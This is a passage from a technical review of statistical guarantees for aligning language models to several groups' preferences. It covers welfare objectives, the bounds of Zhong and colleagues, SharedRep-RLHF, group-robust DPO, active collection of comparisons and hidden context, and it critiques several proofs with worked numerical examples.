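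The proof doesn't need the restriction to deterministic policies, since the three-term argument works for any set of policies, including lotteries. But the restriction changes the benchmark against which suboptimality is measured. Suppose two groups want opposite responses on each of three equally common prompts, with a reward of 1 for the favourite and 0 for the other. A deterministic policy can at best satisfy one group on two prompts and the other on one, for a maximin welfare of 1/3, while a coin flip achieves 1/2. So a policy with zero suboptimality in the theorem's sense can be 1/6 short of the best lottery. With 101 such prompts the shortfall is only about 0.005, because a deterministic policy can split the prompts almost evenly between the groups.

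### The lower bound

Zhong and colleagues also prove that for r > 6, C ≥ 2 and n at least a constant times rC², every algorithm has a suboptimality of at least a constant times C√(r/n) on some problem with C* ≤ C. Their proof copies the hard single-group problem of Zhu and colleagues M times. When all groups have the same rewards, utilitarian, Nash and maximin welfare all equal the common value, so the same construction proves the bound for all three.

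The proof also copies the comparisons, giving every group the same dataset. This is a weakness because the model assumes that groups choose independently. If 24 groups with the same rewards each supplied n independent comparisons, an algorithm could pool all 24n comparisons and reduce the error by a factor of 4.9.

The result should hold for maximin welfare with a different construction, in which one group is worse off than all the others under every policy. Maximin welfare then equals that group's value, and only that group's n comparisons help to estimate its r coordinates.

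Such a repair is unlikely for utilitarian welfare. Estimating each group separately and then averaging gives an error of about C√(d/(Mn)) in large samples. Up to constants, this is smaller than C√(r/n) once M exceeds d/r, which is 200 groups for d = 1,000 and r = 5. The same reasoning applies to Nash welfare with a positive floor, because small errors change it by approximately their weighted average.

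### The factor M in the March 2024 version

The March 2024 version has a weaker upper bound, with an additional factor of M for all three objectives, and a lower bound of CM√(r/n). The paper infers from these results that learning for several groups requires more data than learning for one. The factor has a different source under each objective, but it never results from a shortage of information.

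| Objective | Definition in March 2024 | Source of the factor M |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Sum of the groups' rewards | M errors add up |
| Nash | Product of the groups' rewards above their zeros | M errors add up, each multiplied by the other groups' rewards |
| Maximin | Lowest reward above the group's zero | The proof replaces the largest error by the sum of all errors |

Dividing the sum by M removes the factor for utilitarian welfare. With 24 groups, bringing the sum within 0.1 of its maximum means bringing the average within 0.0042, which is why it takes 576 times as many comparisons as bringing the average within 0.1. For maximin welfare, the factor disappears without any change in the objective, because the largest error across groups bounds the error in the minimum.

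For Nash welfare, the geometric mean is the counterpart of the average. If M identical groups each have a best value of 1 and the learned policy gives each of them 1 − Δ, the product of the group values falls by about MΔ for small Δ, and their geometric mean falls by exactly Δ.

The product also hides constants that depend on M. The proof of the upper bound multiplies the error by (2BL)^(M−1), which is 512 for BL = 1 and ten groups. The proof of the lower bound multiplies it by the (M−1)th power of the best reward. It treats that reward as a constant, but in the construction the reward is about 1/r above the group's zero. With r = 9 and ten groups, the factor is about one in 387 million. Both bounds display the same factor M, but their hidden constants differ by a factor of about 200 billion in this example.

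Almost all of the separation therefore comes from summing or multiplying where the single-group analysis has one value. Averaging does not remove the requirement that every group's data cover the same policy, the log M for a guarantee that holds for all groups at once, or the conflict between groups. Zhong and colleagues illustrate the conflict with two groups that have opposite favourites on each of two prompts. Any policy leaves at least one group BL/2 or more below what it would get from a policy chosen for it alone. More data cannot reduce this loss, because it exists even when the rewards are known.

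### Zeros at each group's worst response

For Nash and maximin welfare, the March version sets each group's zero at its worst response, so the algorithm must also estimate that response's reward. The coverage coefficient therefore includes two more policies for each group. One gives the group's truly worst response to every prompt, and the other gives the response that is worst under the pessimistic weights.

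Developers have little reason to collect comparisons of terrible responses, so the coefficient may be large. A further problem is that the pessimistic weights depend on the data and can vary most where data are scarce, so a rarely compared response is especially likely to look worst under them. Single-group pessimism needs data on only one policy, but this choice of zero removes much of that advantage.

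The March objective, an average of per-prompt welfare, is also harder to compute. The same weights θ_m apply to every prompt and determine both the reward and the zero, so the worst case no longer splits into one problem per group.

The proof for Nash and maximin welfare also contains an invalid step. It averages a group's error over prompts before taking the absolute value, which lets errors of opposite sign cancel. These errors may not cancel in the product, where the other groups' rewards give the prompts unequal weight. For example, if a group's error is +0.2 on one of two equally common prompts and −0.2 on the other, and the second group's reward is 1 on the first prompt and 0 on the other, the average error is 0 but the average product is wrong by 0.1. One repair is to average the lengths of the feature vectors over prompts instead of taking the length of their average, which can raise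 the coverage coefficient but not lower it. Applying welfare to the group values also avoids the problem.

### Approximate Pareto efficiency

A policy is Pareto efficient if no alternative makes one group better off without making another worse off. Zhong and colleagues use an approximate version for Nash welfare. At a given prompt, a policy is τ-approximately Pareto efficient if no other response gives every group at least as much reward above that group's zero and gives one group more than 1 + τ times as much. They prove that their pessimistic policy satisfies this definition with τ at most a constant times the product of M, the estimation error, and the prompt's coverage coefficient.

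This factor of M survives when the geometric mean replaces the product. Let W be the Nash welfare of the learned policy and ε its suboptimality. If an alternative multiplies one group's value by 1 + τ and lowers nobody's, its Nash welfare is at least W(1 + τ)^(1/M). It cannot exceed W + ε, so

1 + τ ≤ (1 + ε/W)^M.

Under utilitarian welfare, a gain of g for one group raises the average by g/M, so g can be as large as Mε. The table shows how much one group might still gain without making the others worse off when W = 0.5 and ε = 0.01.

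| Groups M | Possible gain under Nash welfare | Possible gain under utilitarian welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4% | 0.02 |
| 24 | 61% | 0.24 |
| 100 | 624% | 1.00 |

Limiting the gain to 10% with 24 groups under Nash welfare would require an ε of 0.002, and therefore about 25 times as many comparisons. Near-optimal maximin welfare gives no such limit, because a group that is not the worst off can gain any amount without changing the minimum.

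The March proof proves its per-prompt guarantee by applying the general theorem to each prompt alone. However, the policy maximizes worst-case welfare over all prompts together, with one shared set of weights, so its choice on a given prompt may differ from the pessimistic choice for that prompt in isolation. The proof therefore establishes the guarantee for an algorithm that treats each prompt separately, but not for this policy.

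The paper also derives an approximate form of the Pigou–Dalton principle, a fairness property. It requires that Nash welfare fall by at most τ when a transfer narrows the gap between two groups and preserves their total. Such a transfer always raises the product of the two groups' values. Every policy therefore satisfies the property with τ = 0, so the property does not distinguish the learned policy from any other.

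### Sequential decisions

Zhong and colleagues extend the March results to tasks with H steps, such as controlling a robot, in which people compare two whole sequences of actions. The feature difference for a comparison is now the difference between the two sequences' summed features. The rest of the algorithm and the displayed rate are unchanged. The coverage coefficient uses the features of the situations that the best policy visits.

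The error bounds rely heavily on two assumptions. First, the algorithm knows the probability of each next situation after each action. That is realistic for a chatbot that adds one word at a time to its own response, but not for a conversation in which the user's replies matter. Second, the reward range is a constant. If one step can contribute a reward difference of 1 between two sequences, ten steps can contribute 10, and the bound on the estimation error becomes about 4,300 times as large.

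The objective also changes. It multiplies the groups' rewards at each step and sums the products, so a policy that rewards one group at a time can score as low as one that rewards none of them.

### Aggregating rewards first

Park and colleagues combine the groups earlier in the process. They estimate each person's reward function and merge the estimates into one, using a family of rules that satisfy six axioms from social choice theory. They give sample-complexity guarantees for the policy that the merged reward function induces. Their setting allows nonlinear representations and increasing functions other than the logistic to link rewards to choices.

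The statistical argument requires only that changing every person's reward by at most t changes the merged reward by at most a constant times t. Error bounds that hold for all people at once then carry over to the merged reward at the same rate, but they must hold for each response separately. A person's estimated reward may be too high for one response and too low for another, and these errors cancel in the person's average value but not after a nonlinear rule has merged each response's rewards. Coverage must therefore be good for the individual responses that the target policy gives, not just for their average features.

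Training is simple because an ordinary algorithm can maximize the merged reward. But when the merged reward is the lowest group reward for each response, the objective does not account for the fairness of a lottery. If two responses give two groups rewards of (1, 0) and (0, 1), a coin flip between them has a maximin welfare of 1/2 but an average merged reward of 0. Since the average merged reward is linear in the lottery's probabilities, some deterministic policy always maximizes it.

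### The simulation with 24 groups

Zhong and colleagues test their method on synthetic data with 24 groups, 24 features and a shared subspace of dimension 3. With three prompts and nine possible responses to each, there are 729 deterministic policies, few enough for a computer to score every one. In each of 100 repetitions, they compare joint estimation with estimating each group separately and with pooling all comparisons into one reward function. They present the welfare gaps only as a plot.

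The joint model has 135 free parameters, or 5.6 per group, while separate estimation has 24 per group. By large-sample theory, separate estimation should therefore have about 2.1 times the typical error of joint estimation and need about 4.3 times as many comparisons for the same accuracy. This supports joint estimation more clearly than the theorem does at this size.

Pooling fits only 24 parameters to all 24n comparisons, so it has the smallest random error. But it assigns the same rewards to everyone, and the resulting error remains however large n becomes. This error should matter least for utilitarian welfare, which pooling can roughly match.

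The radius of the confidence sets contains a constant K, which the paper gives as 2.6 in one place and 2.4 in another. With K = 2.6 and δ = 0.05, the radius is about 16/√n. The typical error of joint estimation is about 4.7/√n when choices are close to even, so the radius is more than three times the typical error. The discrepancy in K matters little compared with this gap.

This kind of simulation can show which estimator needs fewer comparisons to reach a good policy. However, it cannot confirm the 1/√n rate for welfare, because with only 729 policies the suboptimality drops to exactly zero once the errors are too small to change which policy ranks first.

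### When there are too many policies to list

Deterministic policies soon become too numerous to enumerate. With nine responses to each of 100 prompts, there are 9¹⁰⁰. Allowing lotteries makes the problem easier. Each lower bound L_m is a minimum of linear functions of the lottery's probabilities, so it is concave, meaning that a mixture of two policies scores at least as high as the corresponding weighted average of their scores. Utilitarian, Nash and maximin welfare preserve concavity, so every local maximum of pessimistic welfare is also a global maximum.

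Training a language model on such an objective is still awkward because the usual methods maximize an average reward. *Projection Optimization* (2025) replaces the nonlinear problem with a series of problems that each maximize a weighted sum of rewards.

In a simple example with two policies, policy A gives groups 1 and 2 rewards (1, 0), policy B gives them (0, 1), and the goal is for both groups to receive at least 1/2. No choice of weights makes the even mixture the only optimum, because unequal weights favor one of the two policies and equal weights make every mixture optimal. The nearest point to A's rewards that meets the goal is (1, 1/2). The direction from A's rewards to that point puts all the weight on group 2, and maximizing group 2's reward yields B. Mixing A and B evenly gives (1/2, 1/2), which meets the goal.

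*Projection Optimization* guarantees sublinear regret, which means the average shortfall per round approaches zero as the number of rounds grows. This optimization error adds to the statistical error. More rounds bring the policy closer to the best one for the estimated rewards, but only more comparisons or better coverage bring the estimates closer to the groups' true rewards.

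## Groups with unequal amounts of data

The bounds so far assume that every group supplies the same number of comparisons, n. Suppose instead that a dataset has 50 features and 10,000 comparisons, 1% of them from a minority group. With constants equal to one, separate estimation has a typical error of √(d/n_m), where d is the number of features and n_m is the number of comparisons from group m. That is √(50/9,900) ≈ 0.07 for the majority and √(50/100) ≈ 0.71 for the minority, ten times as much. If rewards range from 0 to 1, the minority's estimate is nearly useless. In HUMAINE, where the imbalance between ethnic groups is about ten to one, the smallest group's error would be about three times the largest group's.

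### Why the smallest group sets the bound

Zhong and colleagues note that their results remain valid for unequal data if the smallest n_m replaces n. In the example, the bound is then computed as if the majority had also made only 100 comparisons, because the proof uses one radius for all the confidence sets and that radius must be large enough for the group with the least data. Their 24-group simulation hardly tests this problem, since half the groups supply n comparisons and the other half 2n.

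The same dependence appears in a related problem with numerical rewards. *Learning Sequential Decisions from Multiple Sources via Group-Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Xu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) looks for one treatment policy that does well in the worst case across several hospitals. The error bound depends on the smallest hospital's sample size and only logarithmically on the number of hospitals. The paper also analyzes pooling data from similar hospitals, which reduces sampling error but adds a bias that more data cannot remove. In the opening example, pooling the minority with a similar group of 900 comparisons would cut its sampling error from 0.71 to 0.22, so pooling helps if the bias is below about 0.49.

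A bound with a separate radius for each group is tighter. Suppose the best policy's pessimistic value is 0.05 too low for a large group and 0.5 too low for a small one. By the three-term argument, the suboptimality is at most the amount by which these underestimates lower the policy's computed welfare.

| True values of the best policy (large, small) | Utilitarian | Nash | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|
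| 0.6, 0.9 | 0.275 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| 0.9, 0.6 | 0.275 | 0.44 | 0.50 |

Under maximin welfare, the small group's uncertainty matters only to the extent that it exceeds the gap between that group's welfare and the worst-off group's. Having little data on a group therefore does the most damage when that group is also badly off.

### Pessimism and the poorly measured group

Pessimism also affects which policy the algorithm chooses. Suppose that for every policy, the margin of error is 0.05 for the large group and 0.5 for the small group.

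| Policy | Estimated values (large, small) | Lower bounds | Utilitarian | Nash | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90, 0.60 | 0.85, 0.10 | 0.475 | 0.292 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.50, 0.70 | 0.45, 0.20 | 0.325 | 0.300 | 0.20 |

The last three columns apply the welfare functions to the lower bounds. The raw estimates favor A under all three functions. Utilitarian welfare still selects A, because a margin that is the same for every policy cancels out. Maximin and Nash welfare switch to B, which lowers the large group's welfare by 0.40 and raises the small group's by 0.10. That 0.10 gain is much smaller than the small group's margin of error.

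With margins this unequal, the small group has the lowest lower bound under both policies. Pessimistic maximin therefore selects the policy with the highest estimated value for that group, so its choice depends only on the least reliable estimates. Nash welfare is less extreme, and it selects A again when a constant of 2 is added to all rewards, as in the revised method of Zhong and colleagues.

The margins usually differ between policies too, because a group has compared some kinds of response more than others. Pessimism then steers the policy towards responses that the small group has already compared, which may not be the ones it would like best.

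### Dividing a fixed budget

If developers can decide whom to ask, the best way to divide a fixed number of comparisons among groups depends on which error they want to reduce. Suppose group m's error is a_m/√n_m, where n_m is the number of comparisons from that group and a_m is larger for groups whose preferences are harder to estimate. Minimizing the average error requires n_m proportional to a_m^(2/3). Minimizing the largest error requires n_m proportional to a_m², which makes all the errors equal.

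When the groups are equally difficult, both rules divide the budget evenly. If the average is over people instead of groups, each group's error has a weight w_m equal to its share of the population, and the best n_m is proportional to (w_m a_m)^(2/3). The table applies these rules to the opening example, assuming that the minority also makes up 1% of the population.

| Aim | Minority's comparisons | Minority's error | Majority's error |
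|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest standard error of average welfare per person | 100 | 0.71 | 0.071 |
| Smallest average error per person | 446 | 0.33 | 0.072 |
| Smallest average or largest error over groups | 5,000 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The first row differs from the second because independent errors partly cancel in utilitarian welfare, so a group of 1% adds very little to the error in total welfare. Even so, moving 346 comparisons from the majority to the minority more than halves the minority's error and raises the majority's by only 0.001.

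The two group-based rules divide the comparisons differently when the groups differ in difficulty. If a_m is three times as large for the minority as for the majority, minimizing the average error over groups requires the minority to make 68% of the comparisons, and minimizing the largest group error requires it to make 90%.

### SharedRep-RLHF

Often the data already exist, and the only option is to use them better. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) aim to help small groups by learning what these groups have in common with large ones. Their baseline is a version of MaxMin-RLHF with known group labels. It fits a separate reward model to each group, then maximizes the lowest group value minus a KL penalty.

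SharedRep-RLHF gives group m the weights θ_m = B w_m. All groups share the d × K matrix B, and each of its columns represents a trait, such as a taste for short answers. The entries of w_m are non-negative and sum to 1, so each group's weights are a weighted average of the K columns. This is a restricted form of the low-rank model of Zhong and colleagues. The algorithm estimates B and all the w_m together by maximum likelihood, subtracts a penalty for uncertainty, and maximizes the lowest penalized value across groups.

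Sharing has an effect in this model only if K is smaller than the number of groups. With two groups and K = 2, one column of B can equal the first group's weights and the other column the second group's. The joint fit can then produce exactly the same pairs of weight vectors as separate estimation, so the two maximum likelihood estimates are identical. All the main experiments in the paper have two groups and K of at least 2.

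### An error bound that uses everyone's data

The main lemma about estimation, Lemma 3.3, states that with probability at least 1 − δ every group satisfies

‖B̂ŵ_m − θ*_m‖_Σ ≤ C √((d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²N)),

apart from a small regularization term. Here N is the total number of comparisons, and Σ is the covariance of the feature differences over all of them. In the opening example, the lemma would reduce the minority's error from 0.71 to 0.07.

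The lemma's bound cannot be right, because it also applies to a group that has made no comparisons. The likelihood does not depend on such a group's w_m, so every permitted value fits equally well, and no number of comparisons by other groups will identify the correct one. The problem remains if the group has made a few comparisons. Even if B were known exactly, 100 comparisons of one pair with nearly even results would estimate the reward difference with a standard error of about 0.2, yet the lemma's bound goes to zero as other groups supply more data.

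The mistake is in one step of the proof. Let Δ_m be the error in group m's weights, x_i the feature difference in comparison i, and v_i the noise in the choice. The proof has to bound

(1/N) Σ_m Σ_{i in group m} v_i (x_i · Δ_m).

It moves Δ_m outside both sums, as if all groups had the same error vector, and then applies the single-group argument of Zhu and colleagues to the pooled data. It makes the same substitution on the other side of the inequality, replacing the sum of squared errors over groups with ‖Δ_m‖²_Σ for one group.

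Without this step, the argument bounds only an average of the groups' squared errors, weighted by their shares of the data. A group with 1% of the comparisons could have 100 times the average squared error and still satisfy this bound. The bound on a single group's error therefore still depends on n_m, although the lemma seemed to remove that dependence.

The error also affects the algorithm. Because the lemma gives every group the same radius and covariance matrix, the algorithm applies the same penalty for uncertainty to the minority and the majority, even though the minority has less data.

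According to a further theorem, SharedRep-RLHF does better than estimating each group separately, by an amount that approaches a positive constant as N grows. The constant is proportional to the smallest reward gap over all permitted B and w_m, which the theorem assumes is positive. But the permitted matrices include B = 0, which gives all responses the same reward, so the smallest gap is always zero and the assumption can never hold.

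### The term with the fourth power of the gap

The sample-complexity theorem of Mukherjee and colleagues concerns the maximin objective with a KL penalty. For a suboptimality of at most ε, it requires N to be at least a constant times the larger of two quantities. One is the familiar (d + log(1/δ))/(γ²ε²) times a squared coverage coefficient. The other does not depend on ε:

ψ × ((log|Y| + 2) / Δ_min)⁴.

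Here |Y| is the number of possible responses, and ψ depends on the dimension, the coverage and the strength of the KL penalty. When Δ_min is small, the exact expression is larger by a logarithmic factor.

Δ_min is the smallest difference in entropy between the policy that would be best for the worst-off group alone and the policy that would be best for any other group alone. Under the KL penalty, the best policy for group m gives each response a probability proportional to π₀(a|s)e^(ηR_m(s,a)), and its entropy measures how widely it spreads that probability. The theorem uses entropy because, by Lemma 4.1, the worst-off group is always the one whose policy has the highest entropy.

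The requirement can be very large. With 100 possible responses, reducing Δ_min from 0.5 to 0.25 multiplies this part of the bound by about 31. For responses of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, log|Y| is about 1,082, and (log|Y| + 2)⁴ exceeds a trillion.

A simple example refutes the lemma. Suppose π₀ gives each of two responses half the time, and η = 1. Group 1's rewards for the responses are 1 and 0, and group 2's are both 0. The entropies are 0.58 and 0.69, so the lemma correctly implies that group 2 is worst off. Adding 2 to both of group 2's rewards leaves its entropy at 0.69, because the constant cancels when the probabilities are normalized. But group 1 is now worst off, since it gets at most 1 while group 2 gets 2 under every policy.

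In a remark added to the version published at the AAAI conference in March 2026, Mukherjee and colleagues acknowledge that comparisons don't determine each group's constant, but argue that the linear model restricts rewards enough to make groups comparable. However, the lemma fails even when both groups' rewards run from 0 to 1. Suppose π₀ gives ten responses equally often. Group 1's reward is 1 for the first response and 0 for the others, and group 2's rewards are the reverse. With η = 1, the maximin policy gives the first response 23% of the time, so the group values are 0.23 and 0.77. Group 1 is worse off but has the lower entropy, 2.23 compared with 2.28.

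The proof has two errors. It drops the constant that normalizes each group's probabilities, although this constant differs between groups. It also replaces an average over the maximin policy's responses with an average over responses from the group's own best policy. The conference version repeats both lemmas and the theorem, renumbered, and the AAAI page for the paper by Mukherjee and colleagues shows no correction.

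Maximin welfare does not require an algorithm to identify the worst-off group, so the gap term, which Mukherjee and colleagues attribute to identifying that group, would be unnecessary even if the lemma were true. If two groups have values of 0.500 and 0.501, mistaking one for the other changes the estimated minimum by at most 0.001 plus the estimation error. If every group's estimated value is accurate to within t, so is the estimated minimum, which is why the maximin bound of Zhong and colleagues contains no gap term.

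The term can be very misleading in symmetric problems. In the opening example with options A, C and B, the two groups have mirror-image rewards. If π₀ is uniform, their entropies are equal, so Δ_min is zero and the theorem requires infinitely many comparisons, even though it is easy to estimate both reward functions and choose C.

### What the experiments found

The method may still work in practice despite the errors in the theory. In one experiment, a GPT-2 model continues the first few words of film reviews from the IMDb dataset. The majority wants short reviews. The minority's score gives a weight of 70% to positive sentiment and 30% to brevity, so both groups value brevity. Another experiment uses Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Both groups give correctness a weight of 20%, but the majority gives the other 80% to brevity and the minority gives it to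 detailed Socratic explanation.

The experiment simulated each group's choices by always picking the higher-scoring response in a pair, without the logistic noise that the theory assumes. The table gives the minority's average score under each method.

| Minority's share of the data | IMDb, MaxMin-RLHF | IMDb, SharedRep-RLHF | GSM8K, MaxMin-RLHF | GSM8K, SharedRep-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
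| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | not tested | not tested | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

A maximin policy trained on the true scores reached 0.808 on IMDb and 0.415 on GSM8K. On IMDb, SharedRep-RLHF was better for the minority at every minority share. The majority gained even more when the minority was smallest, from 0.445 to 0.693, perhaps because a badly estimated minority reward had been distorting the policy for everyone. On GSM8K, SharedRep-RLHF did better at minority shares of 1%, 5% and 10% but worse at 15% and 20%.

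With two groups and K ≥ 2, the linear model is unrestricted, so any benefit must come from how the networks train. A plausible explanation is that the majority's data shape most of the shared layer, which pulls the minority's estimated reward towards the majority's. This would help when the minority has little data and hurt when it has enough to estimate its reward separately, as on GSM8K.

The GSM8K results are also erratic, though. The baseline did better with 1% minority data than with 5% or 10%, and SharedRep-RLHF's score fell from 0.310 to 0.270 as the minority's share rose from 1% to 20%. A shortage of data doesn't explain either pattern, and neither do the reported error margins of 0.002 to 0.004, which are too small and probably leave out variation between training runs.

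In a third experiment, on chatbot dialogue, the majority rather than the minority had the lower score. With a 1% minority, SharedRep-RLHF raised the minority's score from −0.038 to 0.017 but lowered the majority's from −0.119 to −0.329. This was a worse result by the maximin standard that the method is meant to serve, because the lowest group score fell.

### Reweighting the comparisons

A simpler remedy is to give each minority comparison more weight. In the opening example, a weight of 99 would give the groups equal influence on training. A single reward function is still inadequate after this reweighting. In the 24-group simulation, Zhong and colleagues fitted one pooled reward model with equal weight per comparison and another with equal weight per group, and both fell well short of the best Nash welfare.

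*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) adapts the groups' weights during training. The method extends DPO, which trains a policy directly on comparisons, to minimize the largest of the groups' average losses. It adds the group's name or index to the prompt so that the policy can respond differently to each group, which is easier than finding one response that serves them all.

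Each group m has a weight α_m, and the weights add up to 1. One training step works as follows.

1. Draw a group with probability n_m/N, and draw one of its comparisons.
2. Compute the loss ℓ on that comparison and multiply α_m by e^(ηNℓ/n_m), where η is now a step size. Then rescale the weights to add up to 1.
3. Adjust the policy to reduce the loss, with a step proportional to α_m N/n_m.

The factor N/n_m compensates for how rarely the algorithm draws a small group. Groups with a high cumulative loss gain weight, so training concentrates on them.

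For losses that are convex, bounded and not too steep, Ramesh and colleagues prove that after T steps the expected worst-group loss of the averaged policy is within a constant times 1/√T of the minimum. These conditions hold when only the last layer of a language model is trained. The constant can depend heavily on the imbalance in group sizes. A group with 1% of the data supplies 1% of the draws, each multiplied by 100, which makes the variance of the steps up to about 100 times as high. Reaching the same accuracy may take about 100 times as many steps.

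T is the number of training steps, not comparisons, so the theorem is about optimization on a given dataset. If the minority made 100 comparisons, a long training run finds the policy with the lowest worst-group loss on the training data, but that policy may have memorized those 100 comparisons. The minority's training loss is then low and its weight falls, although the policy may serve the minority badly on new prompts.

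Worst-group loss also differs from maximin welfare. Under an accurate model, a group whose members choose almost at random has a loss near log 2 ≈ 0.69, compared with about 0.19 for a group with a reward difference of 3 between the responses. The algorithm therefore gives most of its weight to the inconsistent group, even if nothing can reduce that group's loss.

The synthetic experiments by Ramesh and colleagues use two groups and 300 comparisons. When the groups differed mainly in size, fixed weights inversely proportional to group size did almost as well as adaptive ones. Adaptive weights had a clearer advantage when one group's preferences were also harder to learn.

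They then fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a small language model, on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. Averaged over five runs, the adaptive method achieved a lower worst-group loss and a higher worst-group accuracy than ordinary training. If the group numbers follow the order in which the paper lists the countries, the model did worst on Egypt and Japan, which had 570 and 712 questions, while China had only 309. The model already did poorly on Egypt and Japan before this stage of training, so dataset size was a poor guide to which groups it would do worst on.

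### Collecting more comparisons where they are needed

Unlike reweighting, collecting new comparisons adds information about the minority. Researchers in multi-distribution learning study how many samples are necessary when the learner can choose which group each new sample comes from. The goal is a single prediction rule whose worst-group error across k groups is within ε of the best achievable.

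According to *Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling* (2025), a series of papers beginning with *On-Demand Sampling* by Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao (2022) established that about (d + k)/ε² samples are enough, ignoring logarithms, where d measures the complexity of the class of rules. When some rule predicts perfectly for every group, (d + k)/ε samples are enough, but a learner that fixes its sampling plan in advance needs at least a constant times dk/ε. For d = 50, k = 100 and ε = 0.1, these last two quantities are 1,500 and 50,000, ignoring constants.

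Intuitively, the sum arises because learning a rule takes a number of samples proportional to d, and checking how well it serves each group takes a further number proportional to k. An adaptive learner can draw most of its samples from the groups that turn out to be badly served. A learner with a fixed plan must allocate its samples before these groups are identified, so it has to collect enough data to learn from every group.

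The adaptive algorithms in that series of papers need a number of sampling rounds that grows as a power of 1/ε. With human annotators, each round could require another wave of recruitment. *Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling* presents an algorithm that keeps the (d + k)/ε² rate with only about √k rounds, which is 10 for 100 groups if we ignore logarithms.

The result doesn't transfer directly to welfare. A labelled example shows whether a prediction is wrong, but a comparison of two responses provides little information about a policy that would give a third. A learner would therefore have to ask groups about its current policy's responses. The shared low-rank model achieves a similar saving on a fixed dataset, but only if the groups' preferences have that structure.

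Algorithms for choosing comparisons are usually designed to learn as much as possible about the reward model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes methods that select the annotator along with the comparison, using a separate consistency parameter for each annotator. Selecting annotators this way could worsen an imbalance between groups. For near-even choices, the information in an answer is proportional to the square of the consistency parameter, so an annotator with a value of 2 provides 16 times as much as one with a value of 0.5. An algorithm that only maximizes total information would keep selecting the more consistent annotators, regardless of their group.

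*Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) divides its budget more flexibly, although between objectives such as helpfulness and harmlessness rather than groups of people. Each unit of the budget covers one judgment of one pair of responses under one objective. Two of the methods it compares against, ActiveDPO and APO, have to collect judgments under every objective for each pair they select. If a budget were divided between groups in the same way, a developer could ask the minority a question without also having to ask the majority.

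Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, build a welfare function into the choice itself. An AI model first predicts every person's answer to every comparison, and a limited budget then pays for some true answers. They define a person's utility U as 1 minus the average squared error of the labels that will represent that person in training. The algorithm repeatedly buys the answer with the largest estimated gain in welfare, which is approximately

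(expected reduction in error) × (priority weight) × (U + 0.5)^(ρ−1).

The parameter ρ corresponds to the power p in the power-mean family. With ρ = −5, an answer from someone with a utility of 0.6 counts 4.25 times as much as an equally informative answer from someone at 0.9. Always choosing the answer with the largest gain exactly maximizes the estimated welfare function, because each answer improves only one person's labels and further answers from the same person bring diminishing returns. Ding and colleagues also prove that maximizing average utility can leave a group with almost no utility, even when the budget could have met every group's minimum requirement.

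In experiments with simulated people, collecting 20% of the answers closed 75–86% of the gap in preference prediction between policies trained only on AI labels and policies trained only on true labels. That run used ρ = −5 and gave double weight to a designated tenth of the people. But welfare here means the accuracy of the labels, so the optimality result does not bound how much value the final policy gives anyone.

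The method also relies on other AI models to estimate where the predictions are wrong. Suppose all the models assign a probability of 0.9 to an answer that members of some group never give. The estimated squared error is 0.09 but the true one is 0.81, so the algorithm gives that group low priority when choosing whom to ask. Collecting 100 randomly chosen answers from each group would reveal the problem, because the margin of error on the average is 0.14 with 95% confidence, by Hoeffding's inequality.

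## Comparisons without group labels

The guarantees so far require every comparison to be labeled with the group that made it. Many datasets have no such labels, or they record nationality when the disagreement is about religion.

Suppose two groups of equal size disagree about responses A and B. Group 1 prefers A by 2 units of reward and group 2 prefers B by 2 units. Members of group 1 choose A 88% of the time and members of group 2 choose it 12% of the time, so A wins half of all comparisons. If each person answers once, this population produces the same distribution of data as one where everyone is indifferent, however many people take part. But choosing A over B lowers reward by 2 units for half the people in the split population and for nobody in the indifferent one.

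### What a repeated question adds

Asking each person the same question twice distinguishes the two populations. In the split population, a person's two answers agree with probability 0.88² + 0.12² ≈ 0.79, compared with 0.50 in the indifferent one. By Hoeffding's inequality, 88 people are enough to tell these rates apart with 95% probability.

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, generalize this. They code each answer as +1 or −1 and let m be a person's average answer to a given question. They call the variance of m over the population persistent disagreement, written τ. One anonymous answer per person determines the mean of m but not τ. With two answers per person, τ equals the covariance between the answers, because a person's answers are independent once m is fixed. Equivalently, τ/2 is the rate at which two different people disagree minus the rate at which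 one person's two answers disagree. In the split population these rates are 50% and 21%, so τ is 0.58.

The independence assumption is fragile. If 58% of an indifferent population remember their first answer and repeat it, the two answers also agree 79% of the time.

Two answers per person don't determine the whole distribution of preferences either. Suppose that 31% of people prefer A by 4 units, another 31% prefer B by 4 units, and the rest are indifferent. A still wins half the comparisons and repeated answers still agree 79% of the time, but the worst-off group now loses 4 units from the wrong choice instead of 2. Four answers per person would only barely distinguish the two populations, because all four agree for 60% of people in the original split population and for 62% in this one.

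### The Borda count

Developers usually fit one reward function to the mixed data anyway. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the model's input, such as an annotator's group. Their main theorem is that the fitted rewards rank responses by Borda count, the average probability that a random person prefers a response to a random alternative.

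The proof is short if all pairs are equally common and the reward function can take any values. At the best fit, the predicted and observed win rates match for every response a:

Σ_b σ(R̂(a) − R̂(b)) = Σ_b P(a preferred to b).

The left-hand side is larger for responses with a higher R̂(a), and the right-hand side is proportional to the Borda count, so the two rankings agree. (Siththaranjan and colleagues add a small penalty on large rewards, which doesn't change the argument.)

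The Borda count depends on which alternatives are in the data. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two equal groups.

| Response | Reward to group 1 | Reward to group 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Y | 1 | 9 | 5.0 |
| Z | 4 | 4 | 4.0 |

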